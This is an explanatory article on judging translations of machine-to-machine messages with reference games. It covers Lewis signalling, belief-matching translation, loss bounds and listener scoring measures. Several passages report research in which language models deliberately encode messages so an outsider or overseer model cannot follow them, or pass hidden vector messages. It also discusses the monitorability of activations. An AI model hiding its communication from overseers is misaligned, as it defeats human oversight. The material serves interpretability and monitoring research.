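# Testing translations of machine messages with human listeners: reference games and how to score them

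## Machine messages, translations and the reference game

Artificial agents that have to cooperate can pass each other messages that people cannot read. The messages may be arbitrary symbols, lists of numbers, or sentences whose words have drifted from their ordinary meanings. A *machine message* is anything a system passes to another system or between its own parts. A *translation* is natural-language text offered as the meaning of such a message, and the *translator* is the person or model that produces it.

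A translation of a machine message can read well and still be wrong, and there is no dictionary to check it against. One way to test it is to give it to a *listener*, a person or model who must choose what it refers to. The usual setting is a *reference game*, in which a speaker describes one item, the *target*, and the listener has to pick it out from a set that also contains wrong candidates, the *distractors*. If listeners who see only the translation keep finding the target, the translation keeps at least enough of the message to identify it.

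### How agents arrive at a code

The theory behind the game comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who wanted to explain in *Convention* (1969) how signs can have a conventional meaning without anyone explicitly agreeing on it. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, explain his model with one of his own examples, Paul Revere's lantern code from the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church can see how the British army is coming but can only hang lanterns in the tower, while Revere can act but sees only the lanterns. The sexton's rule matches states of the world to signs (one lantern for land, two for sea), Revere's rule matches signs to actions, and both men gain when the action suits the state. Once the two rules fit together, they form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither man can do better by changing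 only his own rule.

Revere and the sexton could just as well have used two lanterns for land and one for sea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes Lewis's analysis of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, so the lanterns alone don't show which code is in use. Some stable codes also convey less than others. If the sexton hung one lantern whatever he saw, Revere's best response would be some all-purpose preparation, and neither man could improve the result by changing only his own behavior. A code can also give one state its own sign and use a single sign for all the others. A translator therefore can't assume that a code draws the same distinctions as English.

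Lewis assumed that senders and receivers were rational and knew a great deal about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later dropped both assumptions. As Planer and Godfrey-Smith explain, natural selection, trial-and-error learning and imitation of whoever succeeds can all produce the same kind of signalling. These processes keep the habits that work and discard the rest. Training neural networks by reward does the same, which is why networks that train together can develop a working signalling code that no engineer designed.

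### One round of the game

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, turned Lewis's model into a game about photographs. A round goes like this:

1. The game draws two pictures at random, say a cat and a car, and marks one of them as the target.
2. The sender, a small neural network, receives both pictures and the mark. It emits one symbol from a fixed vocabulary of 10 or 100.
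3. The receiver, a separate network, gets the symbol and the same two pictures in random order, without the mark. It points at one of them.
4. If that picture is the target, both networks score 1. Otherwise both score 0.

The symbols mean nothing at the start. Training only makes choices that led to a win more probable, so any use of the symbols that wins is as good as any other. After 50,000 training games, every pair of players won at least 99% of its test rounds, but their codes were very different. With the same pictures and the same reward, a sender designed to compare the two pictures feature by feature used 58 of its 100 symbols, while a sender with a more generic design used two.

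Psychologists have played reference games with people since the 1960s, usually with more than two candidates. Giulianelli (2022), in *Towards Pragmatic Production Strategies for Natural Language Generation Tasks*, formalizes what the message has to accomplish. Before the message arrives, the listener gives each candidate in the set *V* the same probability, 1/|*V*|, which is one in four when there are four pictures. A perfect message raises the target's probability to 1, but in practice experimenters count the round as a success if the listener now finds the target more probable than any other candidate.

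Later versions of the game vary the players and the number of pictures. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), each interaction uses a new speaker and listener drawn from a population. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had models that could already use English play the game with ten candidate images per round, and some of the image sets were of flags.

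### No parallel text

Someone who builds a French–English translation system can start from documents that exist in both languages, but no such documents exist for machine messages. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) nicknamed the agents' language neuralese and pointed out that it has no bilingual speakers. Their example is a pair of simulated cars that must cross the same junction without seeing each other. The cars exchange lists of numbers and do not collide. Someone watching could reasonably think that the cars report their exact coordinates at every step, or that they only signal when they enter and leave the junction.

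Recording what a person says in the same situation does not settle what a machine message means, because the person may choose to communicate something else. A driver might say "you go first" when the machine's message encodes a position. According to Andreas and colleagues, earlier researchers had mostly grouped the situations that produced similar messages and labelled each group by hand. Nearly a decade later, *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still describes the interpretability of such codes as a research gap.

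Labelling symbols by hand can go badly wrong, as a pilot experiment in Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni's *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) shows. The agents had only two symbols for scenes drawn from many kinds of object, yet they came close to solving the game. Each picture reached them as a list of 4,096 numbers. When the researchers inspected the sender, they found that it compared these numbers directly, using rules along the lines of "send symbol 1 if the third number is larger for the target than for the distractor". The symbols had nothing to do with categories such as "red" or "cat", and the same picture could get symbol 1 in one round and symbol 2 in the next, depending on which picture it was paired with. A person who looked through enough rounds could probably still find a pattern and put an English word to it.

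The machine message and the English sentence are about the same world, so a translator can give each to a listener and compare what the listener then believes or, by a different standard of meaning, what the listener then does.

### The kinds of machine message

The symbols in the photograph game are *discrete*, meaning each comes from a fixed list and has the same form every time it appears. A translator can collect every round in which symbol 14 appeared and look for what the targets had in common. The cars' messages are *vectors*, lists of continuous numbers that may never repeat exactly, so the translator must first decide which ones count as the same message.

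*Altered natural language* is harder to recognise because it may look readable. Carmeli and colleagues asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o to describe a target image in ordinary language, using a single word. For photographs, it produced "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat", which most people could work out. For computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, it produced "Varok" and "Zylo", and 64% of its words for those scenes were new. The one-word limit was enough to produce new words, even though the prompt in this condition had not asked for a new language.

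In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) found that tight limits had a similar effect. They set pairs of language-model agents to treat a fictional alien patient. One agent sees the symptoms and the other has the treatment manual. Every character they exchange uses up time, but in some runs they can confer between rounds without penalty. With a budget of 2,000 characters, the agents kept writing in English. With 150 characters and a chance to confer, the more capable models developed codes. One run with GPT 5.4 produced "@L12gA", and one with Claude Opus 4.7 produced "TONE6lg12 bell-ring". Both mean that the other agent should sound a gentle tone near all six faces of the patient for 12 seconds, starting from the left. Separate runs of the same model produced different codes, and the agents had no one to hide their messages from. The researchers measured the drift from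 English by how improbable the messages were under GPT-2, an older language model of English text. A high value means that a message is unlike English, but it doesn't show how well a human reader could understand the message given enough time.

The remaining kind of message never leaves the model. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every piece of the text into a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, which the next layer uses to compute its own. An activation counts as a machine message because one part of the model produces it and a later part uses it. Systems called natural language autoencoders learn to put activations into words. It is harder to decide what the listener should pick out here, because an activation does not come with a photograph of what it refers to.

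### Four roles

A test of a translation has four roles: a machine that sends the message, a translator who renders it, a listener who chooses, and someone who scores the choice. One person or model often takes several of these roles, and a small invented example shows why that matters.

Suppose a sender has emitted symbol 14 in three earlier rounds, for pictures of a duck on a pond, a moored rowing boat and a hill reflected in a lake. The translator looks at these pictures and proposes the gloss "calm". In a new round, the sender emits 14 again. The four pictures are a swan on a lake, a sleeping cat, an empty road and a lit candle, and the target is the swan.

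If the translator is also the listener, she can read "calm", remember the pond and the boat from earlier rounds, and point at the swan. The round counts as a success, but her gloss contributed almost nothing to it. All four pictures are calm, so someone who never saw the earlier rounds may just as well choose the cat. If she had written "still water", that person would have chosen the swan too. A *naive listener* is someone who took no part in making the translation and has not seen the messages behind it. A *private code* is a convention that works only between a particular speaker and listener, as "calm" did here, where the same woman was both.

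Scoring can involve judgement, because the person who compares the listener's choice with a record of the target often also decides which rounds to include and which distractors to show. If the other three pictures had been a lorry, a loaf and a hammer, almost any listener would have picked the target after reading "calm". A translator who does her own scoring might also accept the cat as near enough, or leave the round out as unfair.

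A language model can fill all these roles unnoticed, writing the gloss, reading it in a fresh session and marking the answer. The fresh session removes the memory of earlier rounds, but not the associations that led the model from still water to "calm". Carmeli and colleagues have evidence that such associations can carry information. They told senders to describe images in a way that an outsider could not follow, and had each receiver make up its own scheme separately. When GPT-4o played both parts, it picked the right flag out of ten in up to 71% of rounds, well above the rate for pairs of different models. Their design also includes an *overseer*, a separate model that sees the same images and description but does not know that a special scheme is in use.

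### What a correct choice measures

In a reference game, the target is fixed before the listener reads the translation, so the listener's answer can be scored as right or wrong. A simpler test would be to show people the translation, perhaps with a few of the situations in which the message occurred, and ask whether it sounds plausible. "Calm", next to a pond, a rowing boat and a lake, would probably rate well. But there is no correct answer to check such ratings against. Raters report how well the words fit their expectations, and a fluent translator can meet those expectations without having understood the message.

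The two measures can also disagree in the other direction, when a poor description still leads people to the right picture. In a later part of the photograph study, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni taught the sender the conventional names of 100 kinds of object while it played, so that its symbols corresponded to English words. They then showed people one such word and two pictures, and asked which picture was more related to the word. The sender's word for a picture of the sea was "dolphin". A rater would presumably mark that down as a description, but all ten participants chose the right picture. Eight out of ten chose correctly when the word was "fence" and the picture showed a patch of land. Over 298 pairs of pictures, people chose correctly in 68% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. That figure probably slightly overstates the sender's success, because the researchers drew the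 pairs from rounds in which the machine receiver had already chosen correctly.

A correct choice is evidence about whatever the listener read. Carmeli and colleagues value the game because it can measure whether a code works even when no human can interpret it, which is an advantage for studying codes. But it also means that two machines can score perfectly using raw messages that no one else understands. The score is evidence about a translation only when the listener reads the translation instead of the original message.

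Success between regular partners also doesn't prove that they mean the same thing by a signal, as Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Successful Misunderstandings*. Their agents are in separate surroundings, take turns as sender and receiver, and share only the signal and the reward. For example, agent A might send X in state 1, and B might respond with the action that state 1 requires. When B is the sender, B uses X for state 2, and A responds with the action for state 2. They win every round, so nothing in their experience exposes the mismatch, but no single English translation of X would be right. In the experiments, agents that had settled into such arrangements could not coordinate successfully with a newcomer. Shared interpretations emerged reliably only in populations of at least three agents that all interacted with one another.

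## What a correct translation preserves: theory

Winning the game does not determine what a signal means, so a translator needs a separate definition of equivalent meaning. Andreas and colleagues proposed that two messages mean the same thing if they give a listener the same belief about the speaker's situation. One message can be a list of 64 numbers and the other a two-word phrase, because the comparison is between the probabilities a listener would assign to the speaker's possible situations after receiving each.

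### Same belief, same meaning

In the example of the two cars at the junction, suppose the speaker's car is either in the junction or waiting outside it, and the listener initially thinks both equally likely. A car in the junction sends a certain message 40% of the time, and a waiting car sends it 10% of the time. The chance that the speaker's car is in the junction and sends the message is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the chance that it is waiting and sends the message is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing each by their total, 0.25, gives the listener's belief after receiving the message, (0.8, 0.2).

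This is Bayes' rule, and it works for any number of states. Write *s* for the speaker's state (what the speaker observes), *c* for the context (what the listener observes for herself) and *z* for the message. The belief distribution β is

β(s | z, c) = p(z | s) p(s, c) / Σ p(z | s′) p(s′, c)

Here p(z | s) is the probability that a speaker in state *s* sends *z*, and p(s, c) is the probability that state *s* and context *c* occur together. The sum in the denominator runs over every state *s′* the speaker could be in, so the beliefs add up to 1.

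The context matters because two phrases can refer to the same thing in one context and to different things in another. A listener who sees a large red bird and a small blue one will pick the same bird for "the red one" and "the large one", but if the red bird is the small one, she will pick different birds. A translation therefore has to match the message across all the contexts in which the two might occur.

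Within one context, Andreas and colleagues measure the mismatch between a message *z* and a candidate translation *t* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ β(s | z, c) ln( β(s | z, c) / β(s | t, c) )

For each state, this takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two beliefs, weights it by the belief that the original message produces, and sums the results. The divergence is zero when the beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. The order of the two messages matters. The divergence is infinite if the translation rules out a state that the original leaves open.

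The quality score q(z, t) is the average of this divergence over contexts, with more weight on situations in which speakers are likely to use both *z* and *t*. A low score is good. The translation rule is

tr(z) = arg min q(z, t)

which means: go through the candidate phrases *t* and take the one with the smallest *q*.

A realistic game has too many states and contexts for anyone to add them all up, so Andreas and colleagues estimate *q* by sampling:

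1. Draw speaker states and listener contexts at random, as often as the game produces them.
2. For each pair, draw some other states that the speaker could have been in, given what the listener sees. These serve as distractors.
3. Work out how the message and the candidate phrase would each divide the listener's belief between the true state and the distractors, and compute the divergence.
4. Average the results over the samples, and repeat for every phrase on the list.

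In a talk on the method, Andreas and colleagues illustrate the last step with four candidate phrases for one message. "After you" scores 9.7, "crossing the intersection" 2.3, "going north" 0.5 and "I'm done" 0.2. The method chooses the phrase with the lowest score, so the translation is "I'm done".

The calculation needs p(z | s) for both languages. For the machine language, the researchers trained an additional network to imitate the agent's messages. They had also added random noise to the channel during the agents' training, which gives neighbouring vectors similar probabilities. This partly solves the problem of vectors that never repeat exactly, because nobody has to sort them into groups beforehand. For the human language, the researchers fitted a similar network to records of human games.

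### Shapes and levers

Another way to define the meaning of a message is by what it makes the listener do. Franke's *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning* says that Lewis had already described both kinds of meaning. The indicative meaning of a signal is the set of states in which senders use it, and its imperative meaning is the set of acts it triggers. In Revere's code the two match, since two lanterns indicate an attack by sea and lead him to prepare for one. Andreas and colleagues call translation by belief *semantic* and translation by behaviour *pragmatic*, and they construct an example in which the two differ.

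One language has a separate name for each of three shapes, while the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The speaker secretly receives one of the shapes, and the listener has to pull the lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. The hexagon is large. Suppose that the other two shapes are a small octagon and a large triangle. Players who share the first language always win, but players who share the second can win at most two rounds in three, because "many" covers both the large hexagon and the small octagon.

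Now a translator has to put "hexagon" into the second language. If the listener hears "many", she assigns a probability of one half each to the hexagon and the octagon, and has to guess which lever to pull. If she hears "few", she believes the shape is a triangle. That belief is false, but because the triangle is large, it leads her to pull the correct lever every time.

If a person and a machine only have to finish a job together, "few" is the better translation. Judging by behaviour also has the advantage of weighting mistakes by their consequences. The divergence, by contrast, depends only on probabilities, so confusing two parking spaces can count as much as confusing an empty junction with an occupied one. Researchers apply the behavioural standard to ordinary languages too. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) has two groups of language-model players write in different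 languages, with a translation system between them, and judges the system by how the game turns out. It compares these games with ones that have no messages and ones in which the messages are noise.

For someone who wants to understand the machine, "few" is a bad translation. An engineer reading it in a log would conclude that the machine had misclassified a hexagon as a triangle, and might look for a nonexistent fault in its vision. The translation also works only with this particular pair of levers. If the levers sorted shapes by number of sides instead of size, "few" would send the listener to the wrong lever every time, and "many" would be right. Andreas and colleagues chose the semantic standard because they wanted people to form true beliefs about what a system computes and which distinctions it draws.

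Philosophers who study signalling have found uses for both. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, define the *informational content* of a signal as the probabilities of the states given that signal, which is the belief distribution above without the listener's own observations. It depends only on how common the states are and what the sender does, so it would stay the same even if the receiver responded to every signal with the worst possible act. They define the signal's *functional content* as the states that help explain why the sender and receiver keep using it.

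One of their examples is the vervet monkey's snake call, which makes other monkeys run for the trees. If most calls are false alarms, a translator who matched beliefs would have to write something like "probably nothing, possibly a snake". That describes the monkey's surroundings accurately but leaves out why the call exists, which is to make other monkeys run for the trees because doing so helps them when there is a snake. On the functional account, the call means "Snake!".

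Deceptive signals make a better case for the semantic standard. Franke discusses fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, whose females imitate the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. In his simplified game, the honest state has probability 2/5, the deceptive state has probability 1/5, and the sender gives the same signal in both. After the signal, the receiver should therefore assign a probability of 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator. A translation that preserved this belief would warn a reader about the predator, whereas "come here", which captures the effect on the male, would not. Franke himself prefers a definition under which the flash means only "mate", since the males' response evolved because of the honest flashes.

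Either way, the belief distribution describes what a listener *could* infer from the sender's habits, but the receiving machine may not infer it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) separates *positive signalling*, in which messages correlate with what the sender observes or intends to do, from *positive listening*, in which a message changes the receiver's belief or behaviour. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that a receiver can ignore even a very informative message. A translation that is right about the sender could therefore still misrepresent the exchange.

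An experimenter can check for this by changing the message and watching how the receiver responds. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), one agent passes a fact to another as a vector. When the experimenters replaced the fact, the receiver in a small model pair changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it chose exactly the answer the new fact called for. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) adapts measures of signalling and listening to similar vectors between language models. Such checks are worth running before translation begins because they can show that the receiver uses the message, although they don't show how to put it into English.

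### Rare phrases that fit exactly

A simpler way to translate than either of these is to collect the situations in which the machine sends *z*, see what people say in the same situations, and choose the most frequent phrase. Conventional machine translation works roughly this way, choosing the *t* with the highest p(t | z). Andreas and colleagues show in their talk how this can go wrong. Someone faced with an intimidating formula says "not sure". "Dunno" would be a good translation, but if most people bluff and say "yes", the rule translates "not sure" as "yes".

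An invented example shows the difference. Half of the formulas are hard, and the machine sends *z* for all the hard ones and no others. For a hard formula, 60% of people say "yes", 30% say "no" and 10% say "dunno". For an easy one, half say "yes" and half say "no". The simpler rule picks "yes" because it is the most frequent answer to hard formulas. But a listener who hears "yes" can be only 55% sure that the formula is hard, while one who hears "dunno" can be certain. The divergence from *z* is 0.61 nats for "yes", 0.98 for "no" and zero for "dunno", so belief matching picks "dunno".

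Proposition 2 in *Translating Neuralese* generalizes this. Suppose that people play a game by several strategies, each with its own phrases. In a game about colours, for example, some speakers might go by hue and others by lightness. If every machine message has an exact counterpart (*q* = 0) in one of these strategies, and no exact counterpart in any other, the rule translates every message into that strategy, however few people use it. This follows because *q* can never fall below zero, so the rule chooses a phrase that scores zero over any that scores more.

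Andreas and colleagues add that the strategies may share phrases, as long as no two use the same phrase in the same state. The translation is then a mixture of strategies whose weights depend on the context.

The proposition is about exact matches, and approximate matches are less reliable. If two strategies both come close, the smallest *q* may come from one strategy for one message and the other for the next, so the resulting dictionary would switch between two ways of describing the road. Rare phrases also provide few examples for estimating the beliefs they produce. In the driving game, the candidate list contained only messages that people had sent more than three times, so a phrase that matched perfectly but appeared only once could not be chosen.

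Choosing translations by frequency can lose meaning even where parallel text exists, because one common sentence may be the most likely translation of several different originals. *Lost in Machine Translation* (2019) uses a criterion close to a reference game to prevent this. The translator should choose a sentence that would let a listener pick out the original from among distractors. The listener here has to recover a sentence instead of a state of the world.

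*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) translates agents' messages into English without parallel data, using methods developed for human languages. The translations scored well above those of messages from untrained agents, but they did not match the real captions of the pictures.

### How much reward a translation can lose

A translator who preserves beliefs can't also optimize for the right action, as the shapes example shows. Proposition 1 bounds the resulting loss in reward for games with one message, one action and a reward between 0 and 1. It assumes a *rational* listener, who always takes the action with the highest expected reward given her belief. If q(z, t) is at most D, her expected reward with the translation is at most √(2D) lower than that of a listener who understands the original message.

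The proof has two parts. The first turns divergence into a more convenient distance, the *total variation* δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to the same event. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is at least 2δ². By Jensen's inequality, the average of δ over contexts is then at most √(D/2).

The second part is about reward. Let *u* be the action that suits the original message, and *v* the action the listener takes after reading the translation.

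1. If one belief replaces another at distance δ, the expected value of any reward between 0 and 1 changes by at most δ. So *u* looks at most δ worse under the translation's belief than it did under the original one.
2. Under the translation's belief, *v* looks at least as good as *u*, or a rational listener would not have chosen it.
3. Going back to the original belief costs *v* at most another δ.

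The total loss is at most 2δ. On average that is no more than 2√(D/2), which equals √(2D).

One step of the published proof needs more care. The score *q* gives extra weight to contexts in which both messages are likely, while the reward calculation weights contexts by how often they occur. The argument holds when the two weightings agree, as they do if there is only one context. Otherwise, a phrase could match well in the contexts that *q* weights heavily and badly in others.

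The message at the junction, with its belief of (0.8, 0.2), is an example. Suppose that, among human drivers, "crossing now" produces the belief (0.7, 0.3), "OK" produces (0.5, 0.5) and "after you" produces (0.3, 0.7). For "crossing now", the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3), or 0.107 − 0.081 ≈ 0.026 nats. For "OK", it is 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.193 nats. The last column below shows the loss in the simplest game, in which the listener earns 1 for correctly guessing the other car's location.

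| Phrase | Belief | Divergence *D* (nats) | Bound √(2D) | Loss when guessing the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "crossing now" | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.026 | 0.23 | 0 |
| "OK" | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.193 | 0.62 | 0.3 |
| "after you" | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.534 | 1.03 | 0.6 |

After "crossing now", the listener still guesses that the other car is in the junction, as she would after the original message, so she loses nothing. The gap could matter in a different game, where she can take a certain reward of 0.75 instead of guessing. She would then guess if her belief were 0.8 but take the certain reward if it were 0.7, and lose 0.05.

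After "OK", she has no reason to prefer either answer. If she tosses a coin, her expected reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5. But a rational listener may break ties any way she likes, and if she always answers "waiting", her expected reward is only 0.2, a loss of 0.6, which is just within the bound of 0.62.

For "after you", the bound exceeds 1. No reward in the game can fall by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. This is true whenever *D* is at least 0.5, since √(2 × 0.5) = 1. The hexagon is another such case. The original word gives a probability of 1 and "many" gives one half, so *D* is ln 2, about 0.69, and the bound is 1.18. Proposition 1 is consistent with the shapes example because it guarantees nothing for a match that loose.

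The bound is also strict when the permitted loss is small. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1, *D* has to be 0.005 or less. A translation with a larger *D* can still be good enough in practice. If the original message identifies the state with certainty and the translation gives that state a probability of 0.6, *D* is 0.51 and the guarantee no longer applies, but a listener who guesses the most likely state still gets it right.

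### Where human listeners may depart from the theory

Andreas and colleagues offer the two propositions as results about idealized games, and they tested the method separately, mostly with simulated listeners. People may not fit the idealization. One reason is that the belief distribution assumes the listener reasons from how speakers actually talk. Suppose one candidate face wears a hat and the other wears a hat and glasses. Speakers always say "hat" for the first face, but for the second they say it only a quarter of the time and otherwise mention the glasses. A Bayesian listener who hears "hat" gives the first face a probability of 0.8. A *literal* listener, who considers only whether the word is true, stays at one half. A phrase that in theory matches a machine's belief of (0.8, 0.2) perfectly would leave her as uncertain as "OK" left the driver.

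Literal listeners seem to be common. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, compared a leading Bayesian model of how listeners reason about speakers with a baseline that used only literal meaning and the prior probability of each object. The Bayesian model fitted people's choices well, but no better than the baseline. In three online reference-game experiments, listeners rarely reasoned about the speaker's choice of words.

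Listeners also differ in how they reason, so a phrase that is a good translation for one can be a poor one for another. Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, found that a model with several types of reasoner predicted their data better than a model with only one, especially for listeners. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites earlier work that sorted people into consistently pragmatic, consistently literal and inconsistent responders.

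People's beliefs about the speaker also affect how they interpret a sentence. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* makes this point with children and adults as speakers. Readers may well interpret a sentence differently when they know it stands for a machine's message than when they attribute it to a person, although under the theory they would draw the same conclusion in both cases.

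The method also needs a model of human speech to supply p(t | s) for people. For the driving game, p(t | s) came from 282 recorded games in which players used messages of one to three words. If the model is wrong about when people say "after you", the computed *q* is wrong too, and a low score is not evidence that real listeners would form the right belief. The translator also needs a list of the possible states and how likely each one is. A game supplies this list, but nobody has one for an activation inside a language model.

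The remaining assumption is that some human phrase fits. The rule returns the phrase with the smallest *q* even when that *q* is large, so every message gets a translation, including those that draw a distinction people have no words for. A reader needs to see the score, not just the word, to tell that "many" is a poor match for "hexagon".

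## Turning listeners' choices into a score

The divergence in the translation rule comes from a model of how people talk. A test with listeners gives cruder data, namely which candidate each listener chose in each round. The simplest score is *accuracy*, the share of rounds in which the listener chose the target. With *K* distractors there are *K* + 1 candidates, so a listener who guesses at random will on average choose the target in 1/(*K* + 1) of the rounds. This chance level is 0.5 with one distractor and 0.1 with nine.

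### Correcting for guessing

The same accuracy can be worthless in one game and respectable in another. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, mixes several question formats and so has to put them on one scale. A score of 0.5 shows nothing where guessing gives 1/2, but it is above chance where guessing gives 1/4. The usual correction is

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

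Guessing then scores 0 on average, a perfect listener scores 1, and a listener who does worse than guessing gets a negative score. Suppose listeners choosing between two candidates reach an accuracy of 0.60 with one translator's glosses, and listeners choosing among ten reach 0.45 with another's. The corrected scores are 0.10/0.50 = 0.20 and 0.35/0.90 = 0.39, so the second result is better despite its lower accuracy. When the number of candidates varies between rounds, a tester can correct each round separately and then average the scores, as *MuseBench* (2026) does for questions about audiovisual art.

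The formula assumes that a listener either knows the answer or has no idea. If she knows it in a share *k* of the rounds and guesses at random in the rest, her accuracy is k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for *k* gives the corrected score. But listeners often have partial knowledge. If a gloss lets her rule out eight of ten pictures but not choose between the last two, her accuracy will be 0.5 and her corrected score 0.44. If she sees only those two pictures, her corrected score falls to 0, although she understands the gloss as well as before.

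Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much language models benefit from ruling out weak options in multiple-choice tests. They pooled the answer options from several questions about the same passage and asked models to match each question with its answer. Because the pooled list contains more plausible options, accuracy should fall for models that had relied on elimination but not for those that recognise the right answer. On a test of long passages, the strongest model's accuracy fell by 0.03 and the weakest models' by 0.24. They call this loss the *elimination credit*.

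Researchers also disagree about when to correct for chance and how to model it, according to *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison* (2011). The choice matters mainly when comparing scores across tests, because within one test with a fixed number of candidates, the formula above never changes which translation scores higher. If testers publish the raw accuracy and the number of candidates, readers can make their own correction.

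### Scoring a whole ranking

Accuracy ignores everything except the listener's top choice. If she rates how well each candidate fits the translation, a tester can also count how many distractors the target beat. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, calls the resulting measure *lineup AUC*:

lineup AUC = average over rounds of (distractors rated below the target) / K

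If a listener rates the target above six of eight distractors, the round scores 0.75, although it would count as a failure under accuracy. A listener who rates at random is equally likely to put the target above or below any given distractor, so the chance level is 0.5 however many distractors there are. People give tied ratings more often than programs do, and counting a tie as half a win keeps the chance level at 0.5.

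Lineup AUC can be high even when the top choice is always wrong. A target that always ranks sixth among 100 candidates is above 94 of its 99 distractors, which gives a lineup AUC of 0.95 but an accuracy of zero. It makes sense to report both lineup AUC and accuracy.

AUC stands for "area under the curve". If a listener accepts every candidate she rates above some threshold, lowering the threshold makes her accept more targets but also more distractors. The curve plots the share of targets accepted against the share of distractors accepted, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen target outscores a randomly chosen distractor. AUC covers all thresholds, so the tester doesn't have to pick one.

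Someone who uses a translation in practice has to pick a threshold. An engineer may have a single statement about a machine's state and need to decide whether to believe it, with no alternatives to compare. In an invented pair of rounds, the target scores 0.9 against distractors at 0.8 and 0.7 in the first, and 0.5 against distractors at 0.4 and 0.3 in the second. The lineup AUC, which compares candidates only within a round, is a perfect 1. But a threshold of 0.6 would accept both wrong candidates in the first round and reject the right one in the second, and no other threshold separates the targets from the distractors. When the rounds are pooled, the two targets win only six of their eight comparisons with the four distractors, for an AUC of 0.75. Denamganaï explains that the lineup AUC measures whether the information is there, while the pooled AUC measures whether a fixed threshold can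 use it.

One way to avoid using a threshold is to rate both the statement and its negation and believe whichever scores higher. This only works with a real negation. "The user is asking about copyright" is not the negation of "the user is asking about trademarks", because both could be false.

### Scoring confidence

Ratings on an arbitrary scale rank the candidates but don't show how strongly the listener believes in each one. To measure that, a tester can ask her to divide 100 points among the candidates, and then score the probability she gave to the target. The scoring rule must give her the highest average score when she reports her true beliefs. Suppose she is 70% sure of one picture out of two. If her score is the probability she put on the target, an honest answer scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, but she can raise that to 0.70 by claiming to be certain.

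A *proper scoring rule* removes this incentive. The best known is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the listener gave to the target. Here a listener who honestly reports 70% averages −0.61. If she reports 90% instead, she averages −0.76, and if she reports 100%, her average is minus infinity because she will sometimes be wrong. With four candidates, a listener who divides her points evenly scores ln 0.25, or −1.39.

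Two translations with the same accuracy can have different log scores. For example, a listener might choose the swan after both "still water" and "calm", but give it a probability of 90% after the first and 30% after the second. The log scores are then −0.11 and −1.20, which are 1.28 and 0.18 nats higher than the score for an even split.

If the machine's message supports the belief (0.8, 0.2) and a translation leaves the listener at (0.5, 0.5), her average log score is 0.193 nats worse than if she had held the original belief. This gap equals the divergence of "OK" in the junction example, so experimenters can use people's confidence scores to check a divergence that a translator calculated from a model of human speech.

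With the log score, one confident mistake can make the average much worse. Testers can forbid answers of 0%, or use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth. The Brier score is also proper, and it is never infinite. Neither score distinguishes a misleading translation from a listener who is overconfident about everything, so the same people should also judge some of the comparison conditions described below.

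### Distractors decide what the test is about

A coarse translation can score well when the distractors are random, but the listener needs more detail when they closely resemble the target. Suppose the target is a photograph of a swallow. "Bird" is enough to pick it out from a bridge, a bowl of soup and a tractor, but if the distractors are a swift, a house martin and a sparrow, the listener needs something like "red throat".

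Adding more random distractors does not have the same effect. Eltahir and colleagues replaced every wrong option in their pools with the right answer to a question from an unrelated group, keeping the number of options the same. On the long-passage test, every text model then scored at least as well with twenty options as it had with four in ordinary multiple choice.

Harder distractors can penalize a correct translation. If the machine's message means only "bird", then "bird" is the right translation, but it will fail when the distractors are swifts and martins. A translator who guessed that the bird had a red throat would score better, even though the machine never sent that detail. Before blaming the translation, a tester needs to know whether the receiving machine can find the target among the same candidates.

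It also matters whether the sender saw the distractors. If it did, it may have chosen its message to exclude those specific pictures, as in the photograph game, where the symbol for a picture could change with the picture beside it. Replacing the distractors afterwards would then test the translation on a contrast the message was not chosen to make. If the sender saw only the target, the tester has more freedom to change the distractors.

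For activations, the candidates may be written accounts instead of pictures. Denamganaï describes such candidates by how far their wording differs from a true account and how much of their content is false. A paraphrase changes many words but no claims. A *rival* account changes almost no words but makes at least one claim false, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". An account of another activation changes nearly everything. Distractors that describe other activations test *identification*, which is telling one activation's account from unrelated ones. Rivals test *discrimination*, which is telling a true account from a closely matched false one.

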